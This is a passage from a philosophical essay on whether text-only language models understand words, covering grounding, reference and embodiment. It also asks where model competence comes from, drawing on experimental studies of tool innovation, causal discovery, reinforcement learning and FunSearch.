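Bender's reader is a human who is only mildly deprived. She grew up with a body, senses and company, and she speaks at least one language. She knows that people eat, quarrel and die, that novels have characters and that recipes list ingredients. If she recognises a Thai translation of a novel she knows well, she can match up the names and then the sentences. Her task is the one Harnad called difficult, while a text-only model's task is closer to the one he called impossible, so in this respect the story makes the model's problem look easier than it is.

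In another respect, the thought experiment makes the problem look harder, because the reader cannot practise predicting the next token trillions of times, as a model does in pretraining. If she gave up after ten years, we would learn something about human reading but very little about what the books contain.

The Thai books probably contain more than Bender could find in them. Bender and Koller mention programs by Lample and colleagues (2018) that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without any translated sentences. The method relies on words having similar relations to one another in different languages. A tireless reader could in principle link Thai to English in the same way. Bender could fairly answer that English is outside information too, so this success is no evidence about whether a first language can be learned from text.

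Bender and Koller admitted that if such programs became as accurate as those that learn from translated sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. This is consistent, but a critic who responds to every success this way no longer treats behaviour as evidence about understanding.

### Four senses of "understand"

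Part of the disagreement is about the word. A person can understand "orange" in at least four senses:

1. Using the word correctly, as a fluent speaker would.
2. Inferring with it, for example that an orange will roll off a sloping table.
3. Referring to oranges with it, instead of producing marks that only look like a remark about oranges.
4. Knowing what an orange is like to see, hold, smell and taste.

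Deprivation affects these abilities very differently.

### Using a word correctly

In the octopus story, Bender and Koller predicted that a learner without meaning would fail a sensitive enough test, because people constantly want to say new things and the learner would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. When they typed a plea for help against a bear into a demonstration of GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

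Today's language models give usable advice about bears and can suggest how to build a catapult from an unusual set of materials. A network can evidently learn patterns from text that let it compose suitable replies to new messages, a possibility that Bender and Koller's choice between meaning and memorisation left out. Lacking a body therefore doesn't generally prevent a learner from using words correctly. The octopus overheard only two people, so it had far less to learn from than a language model does. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant to their argument, which is true for meaning as they define it, but the amount makes a large difference to behaviour.

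Their claim also covers only systems trained solely to predict text, which is how they define a language model. They allow that other training data can go beyond form, and give computer code as one example. They say that a model trained on Java programs, without ever seeing what the programs do, could not learn to execute them. But they grant that real collections of code include unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input, and that a learner equipped to interpret these would have partial grounding. Post-training now gives models human ratings and problems whose answers a program can check. A model that runs its own code and sees the result has the information that the model in the Java example lacked.

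Some uses of words might still depend on the senses. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, tested whether models know how language looks and sounds. In each of ten tasks, a model saw 50 labelled examples from two groups of short texts, then had to sort new texts into those groups. Depending on the task, the texts in one group might contain a random capital letter, end with a punctuation mark or contain rhyming words. Six text-only models from 2023 averaged between 45% and 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Larger models, more examples and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, at first scored over 80%. Lee and Lim could not reproduce this result a few weeks later, although GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, scored about as well.

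Lee and Lim compare these models to Jackson's Mary and attribute their failures to the missing senses. The design of the study suggests another explanation for at least some of the tasks. Lee and Lim withheld the rule because a model given it could work out the answer from memorised facts about spelling. The models therefore had some of the relevant information but failed to work out from the examples that they should use it. Detecting a final full stop doesn't require sight either, since it appears in a model's input like any other piece of text, yet all six models scored between 47% and 55% on that task.

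### Drawing inferences

Chalmers thinks that abstract concepts get their content largely from their role in the thinker's reasoning. Some philosophers extend this idea, known as conceptual role, to words in general, so that "orange" means what it does because of its links to "fruit", "peel", "round" and "juice". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend language models on these grounds in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), arguing that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that text carries much information about those relations. They treat reference as optional, since people understand words for things that do not exist.

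The computer scientist William Rapaport had argued along similar lines for decades. Searle and others say that manipulating symbols by their shape (syntax) is never enough for meaning (semantics). Rapaport replies that a mind cannot compare a word directly with a thing outside it. In his view, the mind has one internal state for the word and another for the thing as perceived, and understanding consists of connecting the two, so it is also a relation between internal symbols. In a 2006 article he described Helen Keller's breakthrough at the pump in these terms.

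If Rapaport is right about Keller, a computer might understand in the same way. But Keller could connect the finger movements to the feeling of water, while a text-only model has only the counterpart of the finger movements. Rapaport's account therefore gives more support to the idea that a machine with sensors could understand than to the idea that one without them could. Piantadosi and Hill need the stronger claim that relations among words are enough by themselves.

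Researchers have tested how much of the world's structure those relations carry. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and warm colours matched better than cool ones on average. Since the models had learned only from text, the way people write about orange carries some of the information that places it near red and yellow.

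Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could attach such a structure to something new. They gave GPT-3 a few examples of "left" using small text grids with a symbol marking one position. It could then apply "right", which the examples had not covered. They did the same with colours, using numerical codes. Smaller models mostly failed. These are old models, and the grids and codes were also text. Still, GPT-3 behaved like someone who has memorised a map without knowing where any of it is, but can find the other places after learning where a few are. Harnad's 1% of words would work in a similar way.

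So a learner without a body, senses or company can still make inferences, though perhaps not those that depend on facts nobody writes down. It is also unclear what the learner's map represents, since one structure can fit several different things.

### Referring to things

Ants crawling through sand might happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but they would not have said anything. If a logic student called Luke texts the same words, he has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* whether a language model is more like the ants or more like Luke.

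Knowledge of Peano does little to set Luke apart, because in the example he has hardly any. He has read a single false sentence, and the only notable thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they rely on experts to identify the trees. This is a form of externalism, which Putnam illustrated with Twin Earth and the philosopher Saul Kripke developed for names.

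Mandelkern and Linzen argue against the premise that a model has access only to form. They argue that the words in its training text have a history that connects them to things, whether or not the model knows anything about that history. A model therefore does not need to have seen or touched an apple for its word "apple" to refer to apples. It does need to belong to the linguistic community in the relevant sense, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. Their claim covers only the model's words, and whether the model itself refers to anything is a further question.

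Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept externalism but think that speakers also need intentions. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", what she says depends on whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. According to Kripke, borrowing a name also takes an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection and replied that the intention must be very slight, since small children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities. They warned against setting a higher standard for models.

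Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intentions can be implicit, but they argue that language models lack even implicit ones. One of their reasons is that a network encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the initial vector. Each layer then changes the vector according to the words before it, so "bat" ends up with different vectors after a description of a cave and after a description of a cricket match. They also argue that training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any intentions it has would be intentions to predict tokens. This argument is harder to answer. Defenders can reply that predicting what people write requires tracking what they mean, but tracking other people's intentions is different from having one's own.

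Mollo and Millière offer a reply to this objection. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is referential grounding, which concerns whether an internal state is about something in the world. To be about a thing, the state must carry information about it and must have acquired the *function* of doing so through a history of learning, an idea close to Millikan's. Pretraining rewards a model for producing the most likely text, whether or not it is true. Human feedback can reward it for describing the world accurately, so Mollo and Millière argue that some models with such post-training meet the condition. They add that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this kind of grounding.

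Bender and Koller think isolation from the world blocks reference, but the externalist examples are good evidence against them. People refer to Peano, black holes and ancient Rome without having encountered any of them. The dispute about intentions is still open, but it isn't about deprivation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that their argument is distinct from Bender and Koller's, and it would apply equally to a language model that could see well.

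### Knowing what something is like

Deprivation blocks knowing what an orange tastes like, at least if Mary learns something new when she first sees red. It's harder to say how much else a learner loses with this kind of knowledge. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 words. In earlier studies, people had rated each word on qualities not directly about the senses or movement, such as how exciting it is or how easy it is to picture. They had also rated how much they experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

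The researchers asked the models to rate the same words. At first the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much *human beings* experience each thing. They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the kinds of rating for which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less.

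| Model (2023) | Learned from | Not directly sensory (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The text-only models captured a good deal about smells and movements, but their ratings did not match people's as closely as people's matched each other. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-3.5 had a median correlation of 0.64 with people's average ratings on the kinds of rating that were not directly sensory, and 0.35 on the senses and movement. GPT-4's correlations were 0.77 and 0.57.

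The models did worst where experience matters most, as one would expect if missing experience were the cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement were especially poor either because people seldom describe movements in words or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Better text could improve the results if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

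Learning from images may have helped GPT-4, which improved on GPT-3.5 most in the ratings closely tied to vision. For how visual a thing is, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Ratings of touch also improved, perhaps because seeing a rough surface tells a learner something about how it feels. But the two models differed in more than images, and OpenAI has not published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned only from text, performed comparably to GPT-4, which makes it less certain that images explain GPT-4's lead.

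The test measures what a model knows about other people's experience, so a high score would not show that the model knows what an orange is like. People born blind know a lot about colours without knowing what it is like to see them. A low score is more informative, because it means that the model lacks even the facts about experience that it might have learned from language.

### What cameras and robots add

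The leading models of 2026 learn from images as well as text, so Premise 2 does not describe them. Some networks also control robots. For example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) took in camera images and instructions and moved a robot arm. As machines gain senses and bodies, critics have less reason to say that machines cannot connect words to things, and defenders can less easily blame mistakes on the lack of senses or a body.

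The philosopher John Searle thought that adding cameras and microphones to a computer would not make it understand. In his Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and the answers are so good that people outside think he understands. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes his view that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", because their signals would reach the man as more symbols to look up.

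Harnad is more useful here because he says what would count as success. He thought it far too simple to treat the senses as devices plugged into a finished symbol system. In his view, a learner has to extract from its sensory input the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name to those features. A network that learns from captioned pictures does something like this. By Harnad's 1990 standard, it has at least begun to ground words like "horse", so he and Searle would disagree about it.

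Theorists of embodiment think a camera feed still leaves out several things. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë argued in 2001 that seeing consists largely of knowing how one's view would change if one moved. Someone who sees an orange expects its far side to appear when they walk round it. A network that only receives images does not move, so it is like Held and Hein's carried kittens, although it might learn some of these expectations from video. A robot that learns from its own movements would not have this limitation.

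The feed also lacks other people, and Bender and Koller cite evidence that children need them to learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English could pick up the distinctive sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with someone speaking it, but not from television or radio. In another experiment, toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same thing as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings are strong evidence about children but weak evidence about networks, which learn a great deal of language without anyone to talk to.

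Some theorists think understanding requires a living body, not just perception and movement. On the enactive view, meaning starts with a body's need to keep itself alive, which makes food, heat and injury matter to it. On this view, an orange means something to a thirsty animal but not to a robot arm, which gains nothing by picking it up, however well it does so. If this is right, cameras and motors will never be enough. The view is plausible as an account of why things matter to us, but less plausible as a condition on inferring or referring, because people can understand a sentence about the interior of the Sun, where nothing helps or harms them.

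### Whether a deprived human excuses the machine

Defenders of AI models often argue that the deprived human would do no better. A person who had grown up on text alone would not understand "orange" either, and nobody would take that as proof that human brains cannot understand. At best, this argument explains a model's failures without showing that the model understands, since the person in the argument doesn't understand either.

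It also does not answer the critics with the most developed arguments. Bender and Koller call it "patently unfair" to ask a model that has seen only code to run programs, or to ask one that has never seen text linked to pictures how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They say the unfairness is their point, because it shows what the training left out. They also accept that a learner with suitable data beyond text could learn some meaning. Searle's argument does not depend on the learner failing, since the man in the room gives perfect answers.

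The argument also relies on evidence that we don't readily have for machines. We credit a deprived person with an unused capacity because billions of people with ordinary childhoods have shown that human brains have it. A defender of networks needs similar evidence, such as a network of the same kind that has richer experience and understands what the text-only one does not. The gains that Xu and colleagues link to images provide a little of this evidence, but only for knowledge about experience.

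Whether the person and the model are on a par also depends on the sense of "understand". A child who never had anything but a screen of text would probably not learn to read, let alone explain how to prune an orange tree. Text-only models can explain this, so they use words and draw inferences far better than a real person would in their conditions. Defenders of the models need the parity argument only to excuse them for not knowing what an orange is like, and by using it they concede that the models don't know.

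The argument works better in reverse, with a deprived human who succeeds in learning language. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages he composes with his brainwaves. He learns to use it competently, and one day he writes, "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he has joined their linguistic community and that his words refer to things outside the chamber. If they do, isolation doesn't stop a model's words from referring either.

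Izzy's story has the same gap as Chalmers's thinker/talker, because it assumes that he learns the language. Readers also know that Izzy is human, so they take it for granted that he wants to get out and means what he writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could agree that Izzy's words refer and still deny that a model's do, because in their view he has intentions and the model has none. To extend the conclusion from Izzy to the model, a defender would have to show that the model means something by its words, and no fact about bodies or senses would settle that.

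## Where the competence of language models comes from

A text-only language model gets nearly everything it can do after pretraining from people who had bodies, senses and company. People who discount language models often say that the skill therefore belongs to the training data, because the people who wrote the text did the thinking and the model reproduces some of it. Much of this is right, but people also get most of their skills from others, and a skill learned from others can still be real.

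### Text as a record of other people's experience

Language models learn from text such as repair manuals, field notes and hotel complaints, which pass on what people found out by looking, handling things or asking. A baker who writes "let the dough rest for half an hour or it will spring back" has handled a lot of dough, and a reader who has never touched any can use the sentence to predict what will happen to a pizza base made from unrested dough. People also write down how they reached their conclusions, in proofs, court judgments and arguments on internet forums, so a model gets examples of reasoning as well as its results.

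A text-only model therefore has no experience of its own but has access to other people's through text, whereas Arnobius's child had almost none of his own and no access to anyone else's. The person in the black box imagined by The Gradient's reader is somewhere in between, since some text reaches the box.

The human writing that language models learn from leaves out what writers expect every reader to know and much that is hard to put into words. It also passes on writers' mistakes. For many centuries, scholars repeated Aristotle's view that a heavier object falls proportionally faster. Anyone could have found the error by dropping two stones of different weights from a high wall, but a learner that has only books can do no more than compare them.

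### Abstractions that other people worked out

Text contains facts and arguments, but also a vocabulary that, according to Lupyan et al., is itself a product of collective work. Their main example is number words. Hardly anyone could invent a system of words for exact quantities, but children easily learn one from the people around them. Nicaraguan home signers, who grew up without such a system, have trouble with larger exact quantities even as adults. Every language has thousands of words that are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Learning "debt" or "insulator", for example, saves a person from having to notice a pattern that took others a long time to identify.

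Lupyan et al. also cite evidence that these abstractions affect how people think. People learn a new category more easily if it has a name. Some people who lose language after a stroke find it hard to attend to a single feature of things, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. Strokes can damage more than language, so the stroke evidence is weaker than the naming experiments, which varied only whether the category had a name.

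The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues hold the opposite view, that people use language to communicate thoughts, not to think. They found that the brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic or work out what someone else believes. Lupyan et al. reply that grammar processing may become specialised in the brain even if other kinds of thinking depend on what people learned through language. The reply is compatible with the finding, because a person may do a sum without using the language areas and still have needed number words to learn what a sum is.

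In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) offers a reason why language should be such good training material. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's jacket and the weather, but someone who only needs to know about the bicycle has to find that fact among everything else. Language already leaves out most of the detail that doesn't matter to people. Predicting the next word is therefore far easier than predicting the next frame of a video, and what the network learns from predicting words is closer to what people want to reason about.

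Rothschild also observes that networks trained without language have become very good at single tasks, such as recognising faces or playing Go, but only networks trained on a lot of language reason tolerably well about people, causes, places and numbers together. He says a program trained without language that picks up new games as fast as people do would, for example, prove him wrong. EfficientZero V2 comes close to this on Atari games, but it cannot use what it learns in one game to learn the next.

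Children reason about objects and causes before they have any words, and many animals do so without ever having them. A language model's success shows that a learner can get ideas about objects and causes from language, but a child may get them elsewhere and use language only to label them.

Both accounts partly support giving language models less credit for their competence, since humans created the abstractions the models use. But a printed library contains the same abstractions and cannot use them to answer a question. The network has to extract them from the text and apply them to cases the text doesn't mention, so the text alone can't account for its skill.

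### What people owe to others

Educated people also look less impressive by the same standard. An engineer who designs a bridge relies on calculus, published tables of the strength of steel and reports on bridge collapses. She produced none of these, yet we still credit her with the design. Lupyan et al. write that a language model's intelligence "depends on the cognitive labor of countless human minds", and that ours does too. The best evidence for the claim about humans comes from the children who grew up without company or language.

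So inheritance alone is a bad reason to discount a skill. But the engineer differs from the model in two other ways. She needed far less text, which matters for how efficiently each learns. She can also check some of what she read against her own experience, such as seeing an overloaded shelf bend, and she could run a new test if two tables disagreed.

### Models as cultural technologies

This ability to check and find out is central to the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view of AI. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) compare language models to writing, print, libraries and internet search, which are all ways for people to pass on what others have learned. They argue that it is a mistake to treat the models as individual agents and ask how intelligent they are. Gopnik later developed the idea with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the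 statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, and they added markets and bureaucracies to the list.

In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik compared language models to the stone soup of the folk tale. Travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and the villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken until the soup is very good. In her analogy, the stones are the algorithm, and the villagers are the millions of people who wrote the text and rated the answers.

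Yiu and colleagues distinguish transmission from truth-seeking. Transmission means passing a belief or skill faithfully from one person to another, whether or not it is correct. Children imitate so readily that they copy the pointless steps in a demonstration along with the useful ones. Truth-seeking means working out what the world is like from evidence, and revising the answer when new evidence arrives. A culture needs both, because without discovery there would be nothing to imitate. On this account, pretraining is all transmission, because it rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, even when they were wrong.

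They accept that imitation can produce modestly new things. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They contrast this with innovation, which goes beyond the range of what the learner already knows.

The description of pretraining is accurate, but the comparison with libraries doesn't show that language models can do only what libraries do. A good teacher also passes on culture, and can do things that no library can. The theory's prediction that models trained on text will be good at imitation and bad at innovation is more useful. Yiu and colleagues also propose using the models to sort human abilities. If a model trained only on text can do something, people could learn it by imitation, and if it can't, the ability may require contact with the world. Used carelessly, this rule would make the theory impossible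 to refute, because any ability that models acquired would be reclassified as imitation. The prediction is therefore worth testing only on tasks that its defenders classified as innovation in advance.

### Telling recall from skill

How an ability was learned doesn't settle what the ability is. One chess player may have learned to avoid a trap from a book and another by falling into it, and they may now play identically. Whether to discount the first player's skill depends on whether they only remember the positions in the book or can also handle a new one. A good way to test this is to set a problem in which familiar associations lead to the wrong answer.

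Yiu and colleagues tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models on problems with a missing tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Only the teapot works, but the ruler is tempting because rulers and compasses go together in pencil cases and in text. In a separate task, the researchers asked which object went best with the compass, and the models did nearly as well as the people.

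Finding a substitute was harder for the models. GPT-4 was right 75.9% of the time, less often than the children, and an older OpenAI model was right only 8.9% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33%, so the older model must have favored the wrong objects, presumably by association. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

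Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado soon repeated the test with harder questions and a newer model in *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 new problems with four options each, two of them tempting, and gave them to 100 British adults. They also let the models reason in writing before choosing.

| Study | Guessing | Adults | Children aged 3–7 | GPT-3.5 | Best model |
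|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yiu and colleagues | 33% | 95.7% | 85.2% | 58.9% | GPT-4: 75.9% |
| Gjerde and colleagues | 25% | 85.8% | Not tested | 38.7% | GPT-4o, reasoning in writing: 85.0% |

The models' explanations help to show how they chose. In one problem, the task was to carry water without a glass, and the right answer was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 rejected the cap because swimming caps keep water out. GPT-4o wrote that the cap was waterproof and flexible, and would hold water if turned upside down. Both explanations mentioned that the cap keeps water from passing through, but only GPT-4o could apply this fact to an unusual purpose. Gjerde and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o can break an object down into properties and recombine them. We would expect this from a skill, whereas recall would produce it only if someone had already written about carrying water in a swimming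 cap.

Most of the people in the study said they had solved the problems by picturing the objects. GPT-4o had seen images in training, but it worked through each object in words. A longer version of the study, *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), also tried adding five wrong options, which lowered everyone's accuracy, and replacing the words with pictures, which made little difference to people or GPT-4o. The paper points out that children in the original data trailed adults by more than GPT-4 trailed children, and nobody concluded that children can't innovate.

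Models did worse on a much larger test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). It sets 14,000 household problems in which a model has to name both the object to use and the part of it that solves the problem, such as the sharp tip of a key for opening a sealed box. GPT-5.2 named the intended object 52% of the time, and both the intended object and part only 18% of the time. Qwen3-32B, a small open model from Alibaba, did better, with 62% and 26%.

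Those scores are hard to interpret. The main results compare ten models with one another but not with people, so we can't tell how often a person would pick the intended part. GPT-5.2 also wrote the problems and answers, by starting from an unusual use of an object and inventing a situation that called for it. If it then matched its own answers only 18% of the time, many of the problems may have several reasonable solutions. The model may also find it easier to invent a problem that a tool would solve than to choose the right tool for a problem it is given. That would be a real weakness, because people who need a tool start from the problem.

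### Finding something out by testing

Choosing from a list of familiar objects leaves out the part of innovation that Gopnik considers most important, which is acting on the world to learn something new about it. Developmental psychologists study this with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Sometimes the machine needs two blickets together. The experimenter decides which objects are blickets for each session, so nobody can look it up.

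*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the article by Yiu and colleagues, reports that four-year-olds played with a virtual machine of this type and worked out how it behaved. Language models of the time had trouble drawing the right conclusions from a description of the children's tests and results. The models had the same evidence as the children but had not chosen it. Some models were clearly recalling answers, since they named the team's own published papers on blickets as the source.

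In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), including Gopnik, let adults and models choose their own tests. Participants were given four objects, two of which were "nexioms", the study's name for blickets. Either nexiom switched the machine on under an OR rule, while an AND rule required both. Participants could test any combination as often as they liked before naming the nexioms and the rule.

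There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, so a player begins with 32 hypotheses. A test that reduces the number of hypotheses from *N* to *M* provides log₂(*N*/*M*) bits of information, so five tests that each halved the number would reduce 32 hypotheses to one. The AND rule is harder in practice because no object has an effect on its own, and a player who tries them one at a time may conclude that the machine is broken.

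| Player | Fully correct, AND rule | Fully correct, OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved a larger share of the AND problems than the adults did. When they succeeded, GPT-5 used about 10 tests on average and adults used about 11. GPT-5's lead in problems solved is not very secure, because its 24 trials covered only six pairs of nexioms, four times each. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the "top" human players, but they define top players as those who got everything right, so any model that made a mistake would fall short.

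The study also illustrates why Gopnik cares about action. Some adults only watched another player's tests, and 45% of them identified the right objects under the AND rule, against 69% of those who chose their own tests. Others proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. Adults did best when they saw the results of their own tests, much as the kittens that walked learned more than the kittens they pulled along.

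Samiei and colleagues did not test children, who in earlier studies accepted AND rules more readily than adults. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language models favoured OR rules, as adults do. One would expect this if models learn their habits of thought from text, because adults wrote nearly all of it.

Some of GPT-5's success probably also came from its training data, which may have included two decades of papers on blickets. The task would still resemble the ones in those papers despite the new name. The papers could have taught it a method, but not the answer in each trial, which depended on which two objects the experimenters had picked. GPT-5 had to work that out from its own tests.

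According to the John Templeton Foundation report, Gopnik would see something closer to a two-year-old's intelligence in a system that explored the actual world on its own and revised its beliefs as a result. GPT-5 did a small version of this when it chose its own tests and changed its conclusions, but its world was four objects described in text, someone else had asked the question, and its weights did not change. Gopnik had not changed her mind by July 2026, when she published *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*. Her point is strongest about curiosity, since nobody has to tell a toddler to find out what happens when a cup falls off a table.

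### Skills that nobody wrote down

GPT-5's score doesn't show how much a model can learn from text alone, because OpenAI also trains its reasoning models through practice. Practice can produce skills that no human had, most clearly in board games. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with only the rules of Go. It played against itself, searching ahead from each position for promising moves, and trained a network to predict which moves the search would prefer and who would win. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way.

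People still contributed the rules, the search method and the design of the network, but the system learned its strategy by playing. This refutes the general claim that machines can only repackage human knowledge. We can infer little from it about language models, however, because they learned from human writing. Rothschild points out that board games suit this method because a position has a compact description, the legal moves are few and it is always clear who won. Most questions people ask a language model have none of these features.

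Mathematics and programming have some of them, because a program can often check whether an answer is correct. In training of this type, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and the procedure makes successful attempts more probable and unsuccessful ones less so. In a simple version, it adjusts the weights to increase

(*r* − *b*) × log *p*

for each attempt. Here *p* is the probability the model gave to everything it wrote in that attempt, *r* is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not, and *b* is the share of attempts that succeeded. If two attempts out of eight succeed, *b* is 0.25, so the successful attempts count with a weight of 0.75 and the failures with −0.25. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, nothing changes, so the model learns most from problems that it can solve only sometimes.

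In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that went from pretraining to this kind of practice without studying any worked solutions in between. Its accuracy on a set of difficult competition problems rose from about 16% to over 70%. The checker's feedback showed whether the model's own attempts worked, which the text could not do. Yiu and colleagues were right that pretraining does not reward truth, but this later stage does, within the limits of what a program can check.

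It is debatable how much of the improvement was a new skill. A pretrained model can practise only because learning from text already lets it succeed on some attempts. Perhaps it had most of the ability beforehand, and practice taught it to write out longer solutions and check them. This is plausible for competition problems, which resemble thousands of others with published solutions, but much less so for a problem that nobody had solved.

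An early example with a language model is FunSearch, a program that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues described in *Nature* in December 2023. It dealt with a puzzle related to the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features with three possible values, which makes 81 cards, and three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A collection without a set can have at most 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

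According to the team, people chose the problem, wrote the checker, and wrote a program that built a collection one card at a time, leaving blank the rule for deciding which card to try next. A language model that had learned to write code from human examples then proposed rules for the blank, and the software put the best of them into the model's next prompt so that it could improve on them. The question, the programming language and the general idea of building the collection step by step came from people. The rule that led to 512 cards and the collection itself were new.

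The model made the search possible by proposing rules that were usually sensible programs and occasionally good ones, whereas random changes to a program's text would nearly always stop it from running. The checker threw away a great many bad proposals, much as mathematicians discard most of their ideas, but it could only choose among the rules it received.

AI has since gone much further, and in 2026 it solved open problems in mathematics. No model could have remembered the whole proof of something that nobody had proved. It could have remembered the definitions, the earlier theorems and many of the techniques, but human mathematicians learn these from the same literature. The proofs therefore cannot have come only from the training data, except in the sense that their ingredients were there, which is equally true of nearly every proof by a human.

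The result does not automatically extend to other subjects. A checker can determine within minutes whether a proof is valid, but nobody can check marriage advice or a theory of why a war started in this way. In such areas a model has little to learn from except what people wrote and how they rated its answers, so describing it as a cultural technology fits better.

### Four sources of one skill

Adding whole numbers is a good skill for comparing a child with a model, because researchers know a fair amount about how each learns it. The model in the table is text-only and has also practised on problems with checkable answers.

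| Source | A child | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | A rough sense of quantity, and an exact one up to about three | The network's design, with no built-in idea of number |
| Own experience | Handling, sharing and losing things, and counting on fingers | None in pretraining, but later perhaps the results of programs it runs |
| Other people | Number words, written digits, the method of carrying, a teacher's explanations | Sums, price lists, textbooks and explanations in the training text |
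| Practice | Some years of schoolwork, with corrections | A very large number of attempts, marked by a program |

Removing one source at a time shows how much the others depend on it. A child without other people would keep a rough sense of quantity but probably never form an exact idea of seven. A language model without other people's text would have nothing to start from, although a small network can learn to add from computer-generated sums. A child who can count but hasn't practised addition will still get the answer to a sum slowly, by counting on. A pretrained model that has never practised can also add small numbers, because the answers appear so often in text, but it is more likely to make mistakes with long ones.

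It makes little sense to ask what percentage of a language model's skill comes from its training data, because practice works only on attempts that the training text made possible. Similarly, the word "seven" is no use to a child who can't yet tell one apple from two, and a marked worksheet is no use to one who doesn't know what the plus sign means.

The clearest difference is the order of learning. A child has handled apples for years before anyone explains addition, so the explanation describes something familiar. A text-only model starts with millions of explanations and encounters the things they describe only later, if at all, through a camera or a robot's hand.
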